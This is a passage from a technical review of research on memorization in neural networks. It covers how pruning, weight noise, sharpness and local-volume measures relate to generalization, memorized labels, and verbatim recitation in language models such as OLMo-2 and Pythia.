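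*Finding DoRI* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found that the pictures were still in the model after pruning. The original prompts no longer produced them, but other inputs brought back nearly all of them. A second pruning method, based on Wanda, also left most of the pictures recoverable. Removing 10% of the weights with this second method, instead of 1%, did eliminate the pictures, but it badly damaged the model's ability to generate other images. The two methods also located a given picture in different weights.

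The handful of neurons therefore seems to hold the link between a prompt and a picture, while the picture itself is spread more widely through the model. Hintersdorf and colleagues had already suggested that the neurons they found trigger the copying and that other parts of the model carry it out. The damage tolerance of a memorized picture depends on which inputs the test includes. Removing one neuron can stop the model from producing the picture from its original prompt, but the model's ability to produce it from at least some input is robust. An auditor who tries only the original prompt after pruning could wrongly conclude that the model has forgotten the picture.

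## Weight noise, flat minima and generalization

How much weight noise harms a network depends on the shape of the loss around the trained weights, which researchers can analyze without knowing what any unit does. Training usually brings a network close to a *minimum*, a point from which no small change to the weights lowers the loss. A minimum is *flat* if the loss rises slowly as the weights move away from it and *sharp* if it rises quickly. In the 1990s, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that flat minima generalize better. If they were right, weight noise should do more harm to a network that memorized its training data than to one that learned a general rule.

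### The average cost of noise

Let w be the trained weights and L(w) the training loss. To each weight, add an independent random number νᵢ from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The *expected sharpness* is the average rise in loss:

S(σ) = E[L(w + ν)] − L(w)

For small noise, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

L(w + ν) ≈ L(w) + Σᵢ gᵢνᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼνᵢνⱼ

Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to weight i. H is the *Hessian*, a table whose entry Hᵢⱼ gives the rate at which that slope changes as weight j changes. Now average over the noise. Each νᵢ averages to 0, so the slope terms vanish. The product νᵢνⱼ also averages to 0 when i and j differ, because the two numbers are independent, while νᵢ² averages to σ². Only the diagonal entries of the Hessian remain:

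S(σ) ≈ ½σ² Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ = ½σ² tr(H)

The *trace*, tr(H), is the total curvature over all the weights. Doubling the noise quadruples the damage, as long as the noise is small enough for the approximation to hold.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much quantization raises the loss. Rounding to a grid with step Δ causes errors of up to ±Δ/2. If these errors behave like independent noise, uniform over that range, their variance is Δ²/12 and the loss rises by about Δ²/24 × tr(H). Removing one bit doubles the step and so quadruples the increase.

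Expected sharpness measures the effect of random damage, while *worst-case* sharpness measures the effect of targeted damage, defined as the largest increase in loss from any weight change of length at most ρ. At a minimum of the loss, this increase is about ½ρ²λ, where λ is the largest curvature in any direction. In a network with 1,000 weights, a curvature of 1,000 in one direction and 1 in each of the other 999, a random change of length 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.01 on average, while a change of the same length along the steep direction raises it by 5.

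### Why flatness might help

The oldest argument is about description length. A weight between −1 and 1 that tolerates an error of 0.1 in either direction needs ten possible values, or about 3.3 bits, while one that tolerates an error of only 0.001 needs 1,000 values, or about 10 bits. Over a million weights, the difference is 6.6 million bits. The random labels in the earlier example need 166,000 bits, so a network flat enough to be described in fewer bits couldn't have memorized them all.

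Another argument for flat minima is that the loss surface for new data differs slightly from the one for training data. If the minimum for new data lies 0.1 away in some direction, a network at the training minimum has a loss on new data that is 0.02 above the lowest value when the curvature in that direction is 4, and 2 above it when the curvature is 400. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) describes this intuition and then questions it.

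*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) mentions another argument, based on margins. Changing a classifier's weights moves the boundary between its classes. If the training images stay on the correct side, they weren't close to the boundary, so similar new images will probably fall on the correct side too.

### A guarantee for noisy networks

*PAC-Bayes* bounds make the connection precise. They limit the average error on new data of a network whose weights have been drawn at random from some distribution, such as the trained weights plus noise. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, give this version:

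E[L_new(w + ν)] ≤ L(w) + S(σ) + 4 √( [‖w‖²/(2σ²) + ln(2m/δ)] / m )

The left side is the noisy network's average loss on new data. The right side contains the original network's training loss, its expected sharpness, and a penalty. In the penalty, m is the number of training examples and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The fraction ‖w‖²/(2σ²) measures how far the distribution of noisy trained weights is from a distribution fixed before training, here noise of the same size centered on zero. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of training examples.

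Raising the noise level σ lowers the penalty but raises S(σ). For a network with ‖w‖² = 100, 50,000 training examples and δ = 0.01, the penalty is about 1.27 at σ = 0.1, which is useless as a limit on an error rate that can't exceed 1. At σ = 0.5 the penalty falls to about 0.26, but the guarantee is useful only if the network withstands the larger noise. Real networks often have a far larger ‖w‖², and the guarantee can then be useless at every noise level.

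The bound also has a gap, because it limits the error of the perturbed network and not that of the original, as *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) points out. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) closes the gap by assuming that noise doesn't lower the error on new data. The paper says this should hold for a finished network, but it isn't true of every setting of the weights.

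### Noise and random labels

Because the bound contains ‖w‖² as well as sharpness, low sharpness alone does not guarantee good generalization. Neyshabur and colleagues found that sharpness could also be misleading in practice when they trained VGG networks on parts of CIFAR-10 with either true or random labels. Worst-case sharpness was higher for random labels in the bigger networks, as expected, but lower in the smaller ones. An auditor relying on it there would have mistaken the network trained on true labels for the memorizer.

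They then varied the noise and plotted expected sharpness against a version of the penalty's weight term. Together, these two measures did separate the two kinds of network. At an expected sharpness of 0.05, the weight term was larger for the networks trained on random labels, so they tolerated less noise relative to the size of their weights. The gap widened with more training examples.

In a second experiment, they trained each network on 10,000 correctly labeled images plus a varying number with random labels. All the networks fitted the 10,000 images perfectly, but their test error rose with the number of random labels. Sharpness alone again predicted this rise poorly, and the combined measure did better. On MNIST, however, the combined measure improved as networks grew to 128 hidden units but didn't explain why still larger networks generalized better.

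These experiments support the damage test for memorization, but only when the noise is measured relative to the size of the weights and the networks being compared have the same design and amount of training data.

### Local volume

Expected sharpness measures the damage caused by a fixed amount of noise, whereas *local volume* measures how much of weight space lies within a fixed amount of damage. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) compare other networks with the trained network, which they call the anchor, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two networks' output probabilities, averaged over a set of inputs. The divergence is zero when the outputs are identical, and computing it requires no correct answers. The anchor's neighborhood contains every setting of the weights that can be reached in a straight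 line from the anchor without the divergence reaching a cutoff, usually 0.01 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

Their basic estimator works outward from the anchor:

1. Choose a random direction in weight space.
2. Search along it for the distance r at which the divergence reaches the cutoff.
3. Repeat for k directions, usually 100, and average rⁿ, where n is the number of weights.
4. Multiply the average by the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1.

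With two weights, if r is 1 in half the directions and 2 in the other half, the area is π × (1 + 4)/2, or 2.5π. With 1,000 weights, a direction in which r is twice as large contributes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much, so the longest distance in the sample determines almost the whole estimate.

The estimate is nearly always too small, because the neighborhood is extremely elongated and random directions miss its long axes. Suppose that half of its axes have radius 1 and half have radius 100. Its volume equals that of a ball with radius 10, the geometric mean. But a random direction has a component along many of the short axes, so it reaches the boundary at a distance of only about 1.4. For a network with 4,810 weights, the size of the smallest that Scherlis and Belrose tested, the estimate would be too small by a factor of about 10⁴⁰⁸⁶. Large overestimates are very unlikely, since the chance of overestimating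 the volume by a factor of k is at most 1/k. The estimate is therefore a lower bound, and methods that give larger estimates are better.

Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by choosing flatter directions more often and then correcting for the uneven sampling. They find these directions using the running averages of squared gradients that Adam, a common training algorithm, already stores for each weight. Some volumes would be infinite, because some pixels in their set of handwritten digits are never used and the weights attached to them can change without limit and have no effect. They therefore weight each region by the probability that the random initialization before training would land in it.

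Local volume is then the probability that a randomly drawn network behaves like this one. For Pythia-31M, a language model with 31 million weights, the estimate was 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million. The negative base-2 logarithm of this probability can be read as a description length, here about 1.2 billion bits, or nearly 39 per weight. Computers usually store a weight in 32 bits or fewer, so either the true volume is much larger than the estimate, or the trained weights are far from where initialization usually puts them.

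### A poisoned network during training

According to the *volume hypothesis*, networks generalize because simple functions occupy more of weight space, so training is more likely to find them. If two regions fit the training data equally well and have description lengths of 1,000 and 1,010 bits, the first is 2¹⁰ (1,024) times as large. In its strongest form, the hypothesis is that the training loss and the starting distribution completely determine how likely training is to produce each network. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks, but find it more plausible that volume predicts which low-loss region the network ends up in, even if it doesn't predict where in that region.

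To test the connection with generalization, Scherlis and Belrose trained two copies of ConvNeXt Atto, an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, on CIFAR-10. For one copy, they added a loss term that rewarded poor performance on a separate "poison" set of images. This forces the network to overfit but doesn't implant a backdoor trigger. The poisoned network still fitted its ordinary training data but did worse on new images. By the end of training it also had a smaller local volume than the clean network, even when measured on clean training images, on which the two networks behaved indistinguishably. An auditor might therefore be able to detect the effects of the poisoning without having the poisoned data.

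For much of training, though, the poisoned network had the larger volume, so an auditor who compared the two at 20,000 steps would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Its volume fell below the clean network's only at around 30,000 steps, at about the same time as its losses on the validation images and the poison set began to diverge strongly. Scherlis and Belrose's explanation is that the poison at first slowed all learning, and a network that has learned less takes fewer bits to describe. In their account, the network started to overfit only later.

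Volume also fell steadily as Pythia-31M trained normally. A small volume means the network's behavior takes many bits to specify, and these bits might encode memorized text or useful knowledge. Scherlis and Belrose hope volume estimates will eventually help find backdoors and other hidden behavior, but they did not test this.

### One function, two sets of weights

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) raised what is still the best-known objection to linking flatness with generalization. A ReLU, a common type of unit, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the weights into a ReLU by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 therefore changes the network's sharpness without changing its outputs.

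Take the smallest possible example, f(x) = w₂ · relu(w₁ · x), with a target of 1 at x = 1 and the squared error as the loss. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give f(x) = x for every positive input, and both have zero loss. Now add noise a to w₁ and b to w₂, each with standard deviation 0.1. The error in the output is

- (1 + a)(1 + b) − 1 = a + b + ab for the weights (1, 1), and
- (10 + a)(0.1 + b) − 1 = 0.1a + 10b + ab for the weights (10, 0.1).

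Since a² and b² each average 0.01, the average squared error is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.0001 = 0.0201 in the first case and 0.0001 + 1 + 0.0001 = 1.0002 in the second. The Hessian gives almost the same answers. Its trace, 2(w₁² + w₂²), is 4 in the first case and 200.02 in the second, and multiplying by ½σ² = 0.005 gives 0.02 and 1.0001.

| Weights | Cost of noise with standard deviation 0.1 | Cost of noise equal to 10% of each weight |
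|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.0201 | 0.0201 |
| (10, 0.1) | 1.0002 | 0.0201 |

The two networks give the same outputs and so generalize equally well, yet one looks 50 times as fragile. Making the noise proportional to each weight removes the difference, because both networks then output (1 + 0.1ε₁)(1 + 0.1ε₂), where ε₁ and ε₂ are standard normal. Wang and Bagci scaled the noise to the spread of each weight matrix, which corrects for rescaling a whole layer but not for rescaling a single unit within it.

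Dinh and colleagues show that the same trick works in deeper networks, where it can make the loss steep in many directions at once. It also affects volume. In the example, every pair of positive weights whose product is 1 has zero loss, so the region of low loss is a strip that extends forever along both axes and narrows too slowly for its area to be finite. Dinh and colleagues prove that in networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, every minimum with nonzero weights in both layers has infinite volume by this definition, which makes them all equally flat.

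If we count only the points reachable in a straight line, the neighborhoods of (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have the same area. Fan and colleagues point to a similar case as a sign that such volumes are more robust than other measures. But rescaling does change the volume when the two layers have different numbers of weights. Weighting by the starting distribution also makes the two areas unequal, because initialization is much less likely to produce a weight of 10 than a weight of 1.

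The objection concerns what is possible, and Dinh and colleagues accept that flatter minima had tended to generalize better among those that standard training finds. They conclude that a flatness score means little unless one also specifies how the network represents its function. Unscaled noise levels in a damage test are therefore not comparable between two networks, and someone could make a network look fragile without changing what it does.

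### Flatness in modern networks

If rescaling were the only problem, a measure that ignores it should predict generalization. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this with *adaptive sharpness*, which allows each weight to change in proportion to its size. When the noise on weight i has standard deviation ρ|wᵢ|, the average version is approximately

½ρ² Σᵢ Hᵢᵢwᵢ²

In the example above, this is 0.02 for both sets of weights. Their main experiments used the worst-case version, which earlier work had found more predictive.

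They also measured sharpness both with and without first dividing the outputs by their spread, because a classifier's confidence affects its sharpness. Once a classifier gets every training example right, scaling up its outputs makes it more confident and its loss flatter without changing any answer. For two classes, the curvature of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the output score is p(1 − p), where p is the probability given to the correct class. This is 0.09 at p = 0.9 but only about 0.001 at p = 0.999.

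The table summarizes their results. Several of the networks are *transformers*, the design behind most language models.

| Networks | Number | Were flatter networks more accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| vision transformers trained on ImageNet | 56 | no; sometimes less accurate |
| CLIP, an image-and-text model, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 72 | no clear relation on ordinary images; less accurate on sketches and other unusual images |
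| BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another | 50 | almost no relation (correlation at most 0.04) |
| ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 | 200 | yes among networks trained with the same image alterations; inconsistent overall |
| vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | 200 | no; sometimes less accurate |

Test errors varied widely, from 21.8% to 37.2% in the first group and from about 45% to 95% for the BERT models on one set of misleading sentences. For CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and colleagues tried 12 definitions of sharpness on networks with a training error of at most 1%, a limit meant to ensure that the networks were close to a minimum. None of the definitions consistently predicted how well the networks generalized.

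Sharpness did track the learning rate, with higher rates leading to flatter minima on CIFAR-10. When a network is trained from scratch, a high learning rate often improves generalization too, so flatness appears to predict generalization. When developers fine-tune CLIP, a high learning rate destroys useful features that CLIP learned from a much bigger dataset, and flatness then goes with worse performance on unusual images. The learning rate's effect on both flatness and generalization may explain some of the earlier results in which flatness predicted generalization, because many of those studies compared networks that differed in learning rate or in settings with a similar effect, such as batch size.

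They also studied a simple model in which they knew what determines generalization. Each of its effective weights is the product of two trained weights. With a suitable rescaling, average sharpness equals the sum of the absolute effective weights, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest of them. The sum is a good guide to generalization if the true pattern depends on a few inputs, but the maximum is better if the pattern depends on many inputs about equally. The right measure of sharpness therefore depends on the data, so they doubt that any single measure works everywhere.

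The results of Andriushchenko and colleagues are strong evidence against using noise tolerance to rank normally trained networks. But they deliberately did not compare networks trained with different amounts of wrong labels, so their results don't contradict the finding of Neyshabur and colleagues that networks trained on random labels tolerate less noise relative to their weights.

### Sharper networks that do better

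Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that common methods for improving generalization often lead to sharper minima. They trained convolutional networks and vision transformers on CIFAR and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with and without regularization. The regularization methods included penalizing large weights, randomly altering the training images, and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which is designed to lower the worst loss within a small distance of the current weights. The regularized networks were often sharper by two measures that are unaffected by rescaling layers. They were also often more accurate, more robust to corrupted images and better calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

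The pattern wasn't universal. Flatter minima went with a smaller gap between training and test performance among networks trained without regularization, but not among those trained with altered images and SAM. Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned, whether or not that function is good. In simpler experiments, they moved two classes of points closer together, so that the network had to place the boundary between them more precisely. The minima became sharper even though the networks still classified new points perfectly. Similarly, Jankowski and colleagues found that networks separating 7 from 9 broke sooner than networks separating 0 from 7.

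Confidence might account for part of the difference. Regularization often makes a network less certain about its training examples, and that alone can increase the measured curvature. The sharper minima would then be weak evidence about how complex the learned functions are, but they would still be a problem for using sharpness as a sign of memorization.

Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, prove that flat minima can generalize poorly even in simple problems with smooth, convex loss surfaces, which have no separate valleys. They use a very strict definition of flatness, which requires the training loss to be exactly zero everywhere within a fixed distance of the minimum. They construct a problem in which one such minimum does badly on new data, however many training examples there are, while a sharp minimum of the same problem generalizes as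 well as possible.

A simpler case shows that a minimum can be flat on the training inputs and still give bad results on others. If a certain pixel is zero in every training image, the weights attached to it have no effect on the training loss, so the loss is perfectly flat in those directions. But if those weights are large, the network will make large errors on the first new image where the pixel is not zero.

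Schliserman and colleagues also studied training methods designed to find flat minima. One method follows the exact gradient of the worst nearby loss and reaches a flat minimum, but in some problems that minimum generalizes badly. SAM, which approximates this method with less compute, can end at a sharp minimum. Ordinary gradient descent with a suitable step size generalizes optimally in the same setting. These proofs show that bad cases exist, but they don't show how common such cases are among real networks.

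### More data and smaller volumes

Fan and colleagues asked how the amount of training data affects volume, which they defined as the size of the region, reachable in a straight line, where the training loss stays below 0.1. They trained networks on different fractions of MNIST, then measured all of them on the same small set of images, searching in 500 random directions.

When volume was measured on just 60 images, networks trained only on those images had a much larger volume than networks trained on all 60,000, but their test accuracy was far lower (67.5% against 97.7%). The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10. The larger volume makes sense because many weight settings fit 60 images, and fitting all 60,000 rules out most of those settings.

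Volume shrank as the dataset grew. In the image classifiers, the longest distance the weights could move in a random change before reaching the cutoff followed a power law in the number of training examples. With ten times as many examples, this distance fell by about a third in a small MNIST network and by about half in a similar CIFAR-10 network. Volume depends on this distance raised to the power of the number of weights, so it shrank by an enormous factor.

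A network can tolerate less weight noise either because it memorized wrong labels or because it learned from more correct ones, which makes low tolerance hard for an auditor to interpret. Fan and colleagues found that adding wrongly labeled images shrank the volume much more than adding the same number of correctly labeled ones. Adding about 3% was enough to see an effect, except in a few CIFAR-10 runs. To use this difference, an auditor would need to know how much data the network had learned from.

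Within a single dataset, flatness was associated with better generalization. Networks trained with SAM or with smaller batches had larger volumes and modestly higher test accuracy. The SAM result seems to conflict with Mason-Williams and colleagues' finding that SAM often leads to sharper minima. But the two papers used different measures and mostly different networks, so neither result refutes the other.

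Fan and colleagues got a more surprising result with networks trained on modular arithmetic, where answers are remainders after division by 97. These networks show *grokking*, which means they fit the training examples early on and only much later begin to answer new ones correctly. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss barely changed, the test accuracy rose dramatically and the volume shrank steadily. The network was therefore sharper after it had learned the rule than when it had only memorized examples. A damage test with weight noise could well have ranked the memorizing stage above the later one.

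Fan and colleagues agree with the original idea that training is biased toward large volumes and that most sharp minima are bad, but they think the best solutions are often sharp and that training finds them only with enough data. The evidence for the bias is weaker outside image classification. In modular arithmetic and on an artificial spiral-shaped dataset, networks trained on larger datasets sometimes reached minima with more volume than those trained on the dataset used for the measurement. A large number of small minima could explain this, but Fan and colleagues did not count them.

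### New measures and faulty proxies

Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, argue that earlier measures failed because they looked at the wrong property of the Hessian. Instead of the total or the largest curvature, they measure how *unevenly* curvature is spread over directions. If λᵢ is the curvature in the i-th principal direction of a layer and pᵢ = λᵢ / Σⱼλⱼ is its share of the total, their measure is the negative of the Rényi entropy:

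−Hₐ = −(1 / (1 − a)) × ln Σᵢ pᵢᵃ

The number a sets how much weight the largest shares of curvature receive. With a = 0.5, the measure is −1.39 for four directions of equal curvature. If one direction has 97% of the curvature and the other three have 1% each, the measure rises to −0.50, which counts as sharper. Rescaling a layer multiplies all its curvatures by the same factor and leaves the shares unchanged, so the measure avoids the objection of Dinh and colleagues.

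They report a strong and consistent correlation with the gap between training and test loss, for convolutional networks and vision transformers on CIFAR and TinyImageNet. But they tried several values of a and plotted the one with the highest correlation. Their rule for choosing a from the shape of the curvatures agreed with the best value in 1,451 of 1,630 cases. Their correlation tests didn't include the larger ImageNet, CLIP and BERT models on which earlier measures had failed.

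Even if the correlation holds up, it wouldn't justify the simple damage test. Curvatures of (1, 1, 1, 1) and (100, 100, 100, 100) have the same Rényi sharpness, but ordinary weight noise raises the loss 100 times as much in the second case. Rényi sharpness describes how much the damage depends on the direction of the weight change, which one could study by comparing random changes with targeted ones of the same length.

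Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, examined a shortcut that other researchers had used in place of a measure called relative flatness. The exact measure combines the weights of the last layer with their curvature. The shortcut is an upper bound that is easier to compute:

B = ‖W‖² ‖h‖² (1 − ‖p‖²)

W stands for the last layer's weights, h for the activations that enter the layer, and p for the output probabilities, which depend only on the differences between the classes' scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as scores of 102 and 101. Adding the same numbers to every class's weights therefore changes no prediction, but it can make B arbitrarily large. Even the standard practice of setting one class's weights to zero doubles B on average, compared with weights centered on their mean. The exact measure doesn't change, and Mason-Williams and colleagues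 give the exact formula, so this problem shouldn't affect their results.

The shortcut was also the basis for a *robustness certificate*, a guarantee that no change to the input below a certain size can raise the loss by more than a stated amount. Opazo found a case with three training examples in which the loss rose by more than 210 times the stated amount. All three examples have the same input, but two belong to one class and the third to the other. The best the network can do is give the first class a probability of 2/3. At that point, the two examples of the first class each pull the weights one way with a strength of 1/3, and the third pulls them the other way with a strength of 2/3. The average slope is zero, so the network is at a minimum for the dataset, but the slopes for the individual examples, which the certificate ignored, are not zero.

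Omitting the slope also caused failures in trained networks. In five CIFAR-10 classifiers, the certified distance based on curvature alone allowed a change to internal features that raised the loss above the limit for 24% of the image-and-network pairs. Opazo's corrected bound, which includes the slope, held in every case tested.

Other researchers had used the shortcut to study grokking. Mason-Williams and colleagues cite experiments in which preventing a network from reaching a flatter minimum kept it from moving beyond memorization, which would suggest that flatness helps to cause generalization. Opazo tested adding B to the training loss. Two networks with identical predictions but shifted weights began to behave differently after a single step, but centering the weights first prevented this. In longer runs on CIFAR-10, large shifts made the shortcut suppress generalization substantially,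 and the effect was reversible. The evidence that it specifically delayed generalization after memorization was less consistent. Some of the apparent effect of flatness in such experiments could therefore come from how the network represents its weights.

### What remains in dispute

Supporters of flatness argue that the idea is sound but the measures have been poor. Scherlis and Belrose call the link between flatness and generalization fairly robust despite the counterexamples, and expect volume estimates to become useful for predicting generalization. Zhang, Sun and Liu consider the link strong when researchers measure the spread of curvature instead of its size. Supporters can also point to SAM, which was designed to find flat minima and improves accuracy on many tasks.

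Critics reply that SAM can work for other reasons, and that a good measure shouldn't need a different definition for each dataset. Andriushchenko and colleagues advise against general statements such as "flatter minima generalize better", even as claims about correlation. Mason-Williams and colleagues don't think sharpness is good in itself either, and would interpret it only together with the function the network has learned and the way it was trained.

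Studies disagree less about memorized labels than about generalization as a whole. When networks share a design and a training set except for added wrong labels, those with more wrong labels usually have less noise tolerance or a smaller volume, provided that the noise is adjusted for the size of the weights and training is long enough. An auditor rarely has such a matched network for comparison, and low tolerance could equally come from more training data, a smaller learning rate, less confident outputs or a harder task. These measures also all average the loss or the change in behavior over a dataset, so one memorized item among thousands may hardly affect them.

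## Recited text, facts and reasoning in damaged language models

Averaging over a dataset can hide one memorized item, but it can also help separate thousands of memorized items from the abilities that many inputs share. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) applied this idea by removing the parts of language models' weights that matter least to the average loss, then measuring which behaviors the models had lost.

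### Ordering weights by curvature

The method edits weight matrices in a transformer's MLP layers. These layers process each position in a text separately, and they alternate with the attention layers. For each matrix W, the steps are:

1. Run about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary text through the model. At each token, record the activations a that enter the matrix and the gradient g of the loss with respect to the numbers that leave it.
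2. Average over all the tokens to get two tables, A = E[aaᵀ] for the activations and G = E[ggᵀ] for the gradients.
3. Find the principal directions vⱼ of A, with strengths μⱼ, and the principal directions uᵢ of G, with strengths λᵢ.
4. Rewrite W as a sum of components, one for each pair of directions: W = Σ Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ. The estimated curvature of the loss along a component is λᵢμⱼ.
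5. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero.

If the strengths are 4 and 1 for G and 3 and 1 for A, the four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. Keeping 60% of the curvature then leaves only the first component.

The estimate in step 4 is a standard approximation, K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which makes the calculation feasible by treating activations and gradients as unrelated. The full Hessian for a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has a trillion entries, whereas A and G have a million each. The method computes the loss on tokens sampled from the model's own predictions, so this stage needs no labels or list of memorized passages.

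### Sharp alone, flat on average

Earlier studies found that the loss on a memorized example is unusually sharp. Merullo and colleagues reconcile this finding with removing the flattest components by explaining that the loss is sharp in a different direction for each memorized example.

Suppose a model has memorized 1,000 passages. The loss on each passage has a curvature of 100 in that passage's own direction and no curvature in the directions of the other 999. It also has a curvature of 5 in one direction that all the passages share, which might encode a rule of grammar. Averaged over the 1,000 passages, the curvature is 100/1,000 = 0.1 in each passage's own direction and 5 in the shared one. An edit that removes the flattest directions first will therefore remove everything specific to the passages before it affects the grammar.

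Random weight noise would also harm recitation first in this example. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the formula ½σ² tr(H) gives a rise in loss of 0.005 × 105, or about 0.53, on each memorized passage, and 0.025 on a text that depends only on the shared direction. Unlike the edit, noise also disturbs the shared direction.

In real models, the separation is only partial. In one layer of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data, memorized text activated the flatter half of the directions 23% more strongly than other text, while other text activated the top tenth 26% more strongly than memorized text.

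### Recitation after the edit

Merullo and colleagues collected training passages in which the model, given 64 tokens, predicted the next 48 exactly. They tuned the edit on half of these passages and tested it on the other half. They also tested it on 512 historical quotations whose last eight tokens the model could supply. The final edit kept 60% of the curvature in two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25.

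They compared it with two alternatives. One uses *singular value decomposition* to split a matrix into components, ranks them by their size in the matrix instead of by curvature, and removes the smallest. The other, BalancedSubnet, uses known memorized passages to learn which individual weights to remove.

| Version of OLMo-2 7B | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
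|---|---|---|---|
| unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| flattest components removed | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| smallest singular components removed | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

The quotations are the harder test, because nobody used them to tune any of the edits. BalancedSubnet mostly suppressed text like the passages it had trained on, often by making the model repeat a single word. The other two edits, which order the model's components by curvature or by size, generalized to the quotations much better. In the 7B model, ordering by size worked almost as well as ordering by curvature, so the 7B results alone are weak evidence that curvature makes the difference. The gap was wider in the 1B model, which still recited 27.7% of the quotations after the curvature edit and 39.6% after the size edit.

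The edit also needs more labels than step 1 suggests. Merullo and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and thresholds, and they needed known memorized passages to see which worked. An auditor who doesn't know what a model has memorized couldn't choose the settings this way.

An image classifier with planted wrong labels provides a cleaner check. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with 10% of the labels randomized, then edited the network to remove some of its components. The edit cut the share of wrong labels that the network reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5% and raised its accuracy on the mislabeled images from 10.5% to 66.5%, so the removed components did support the memorized labels. Accuracy on new images also rose, from 67.0% to 71.7%.

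Requiring exact recitation could exaggerate how much text a damaged language model has lost. If each of 48 tokens independently had a 95% chance of surviving the damage, only 8.5% of passages would be recited perfectly. General imprecision probably isn't the main explanation here, because accuracy on a word-sorting task, which also requires an exact answer, stayed at its original 13.6%. Still, some of the text remained in the model. When Merullo and colleagues applied positional changes to the prompts, the average length of the exactly matched text doubled from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens.

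### Arithmetic and rare facts

Merullo and colleagues then ran the edited model on ordinary benchmarks and compared its scores with those of the intact model.

| Behavior | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| factual questions without a source | 74–86% |
| mathematics that relies on arithmetic | 66–74% |
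| memorized passages and quotations | 3–16% |

The damage to mathematics was quite specific. In a word problem about the total number of sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote the same steps as the intact one, ending with 20 + 80 + 160, but answered 220 instead of 260. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 67.5% to 44.7%, while its accuracy at evaluating expressions such as "not true and false" rose from 76.4% to 81.2%.

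Errors that build up over several steps could account for part of the drop. A model that does each calculation correctly 90% of the time solves only 66% of four-step problems. But accuracy also fell sharply on single additions and subtractions of two-digit numbers, so the edit must have damaged the model's ability to do individual calculations.

The damage affected recall of common facts less than recall of rarer ones. Accuracy hardly changed for well-known kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but it lost 78% of its original value for companies' chief executives. The ranking of facts by frequency is only approximate because it came from an older model trained on different data.

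This test therefore makes arithmetic and rare facts look partly memorized, although users want a model to have both. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model memorized individual sums or calculates them with precise components that few other tasks use, since either would have low average curvature. An auditor can use the ordering to judge how widely the model uses a component, but not whether the model memorized the behavior.

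The ordering also depends on the text used to estimate the curvature. Suppose a direction has a curvature of 100 on arithmetic and zero on all other text. If 1% of the sample is arithmetic, the direction's average curvature is 1, which ranks it below the shared direction in the earlier example. If 10% is arithmetic, the average is 10 and it ranks above. Two auditors using different samples could therefore disagree about whether the same ability in the same model is brittle or robust.

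### Ordinary pruning and recitation

Simple pruning also reduces recitation. In *Pruning as a Defense*, Gupta, Waghela and colleagues (2025) pruned Pythia models of five sizes and measured how often they completed training sequences word for word. They tested two levels of pruning on each size and averaged the results. The table shows the results of removing the same proportion of weights from every layer, smallest first.

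| Model | Weights removed | Sequences recited, before and after | Perplexity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 10% and 15% | 0.65%, 0.16% | 24.4, 28.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 15% and 20% | 1.0%, 0.38% | 14.8, 19.6 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 20% and 30% | 1.5%, 0.69% | 9.3, 9.9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% and 40% | 1.8%, 1.2% | 8.2, 9.0 |
| Pythia-12B | 35% and 45% | 2.2%, 1.6% | 7.4, 8.1 |

The smallest model lost three quarters of its recitation and the largest only about a quarter, although a much bigger share of the largest model's weights was pruned. Pruning only the attention layers of the 12B model cut recitation further, to 0.8%, but raised perplexity to 10.8.

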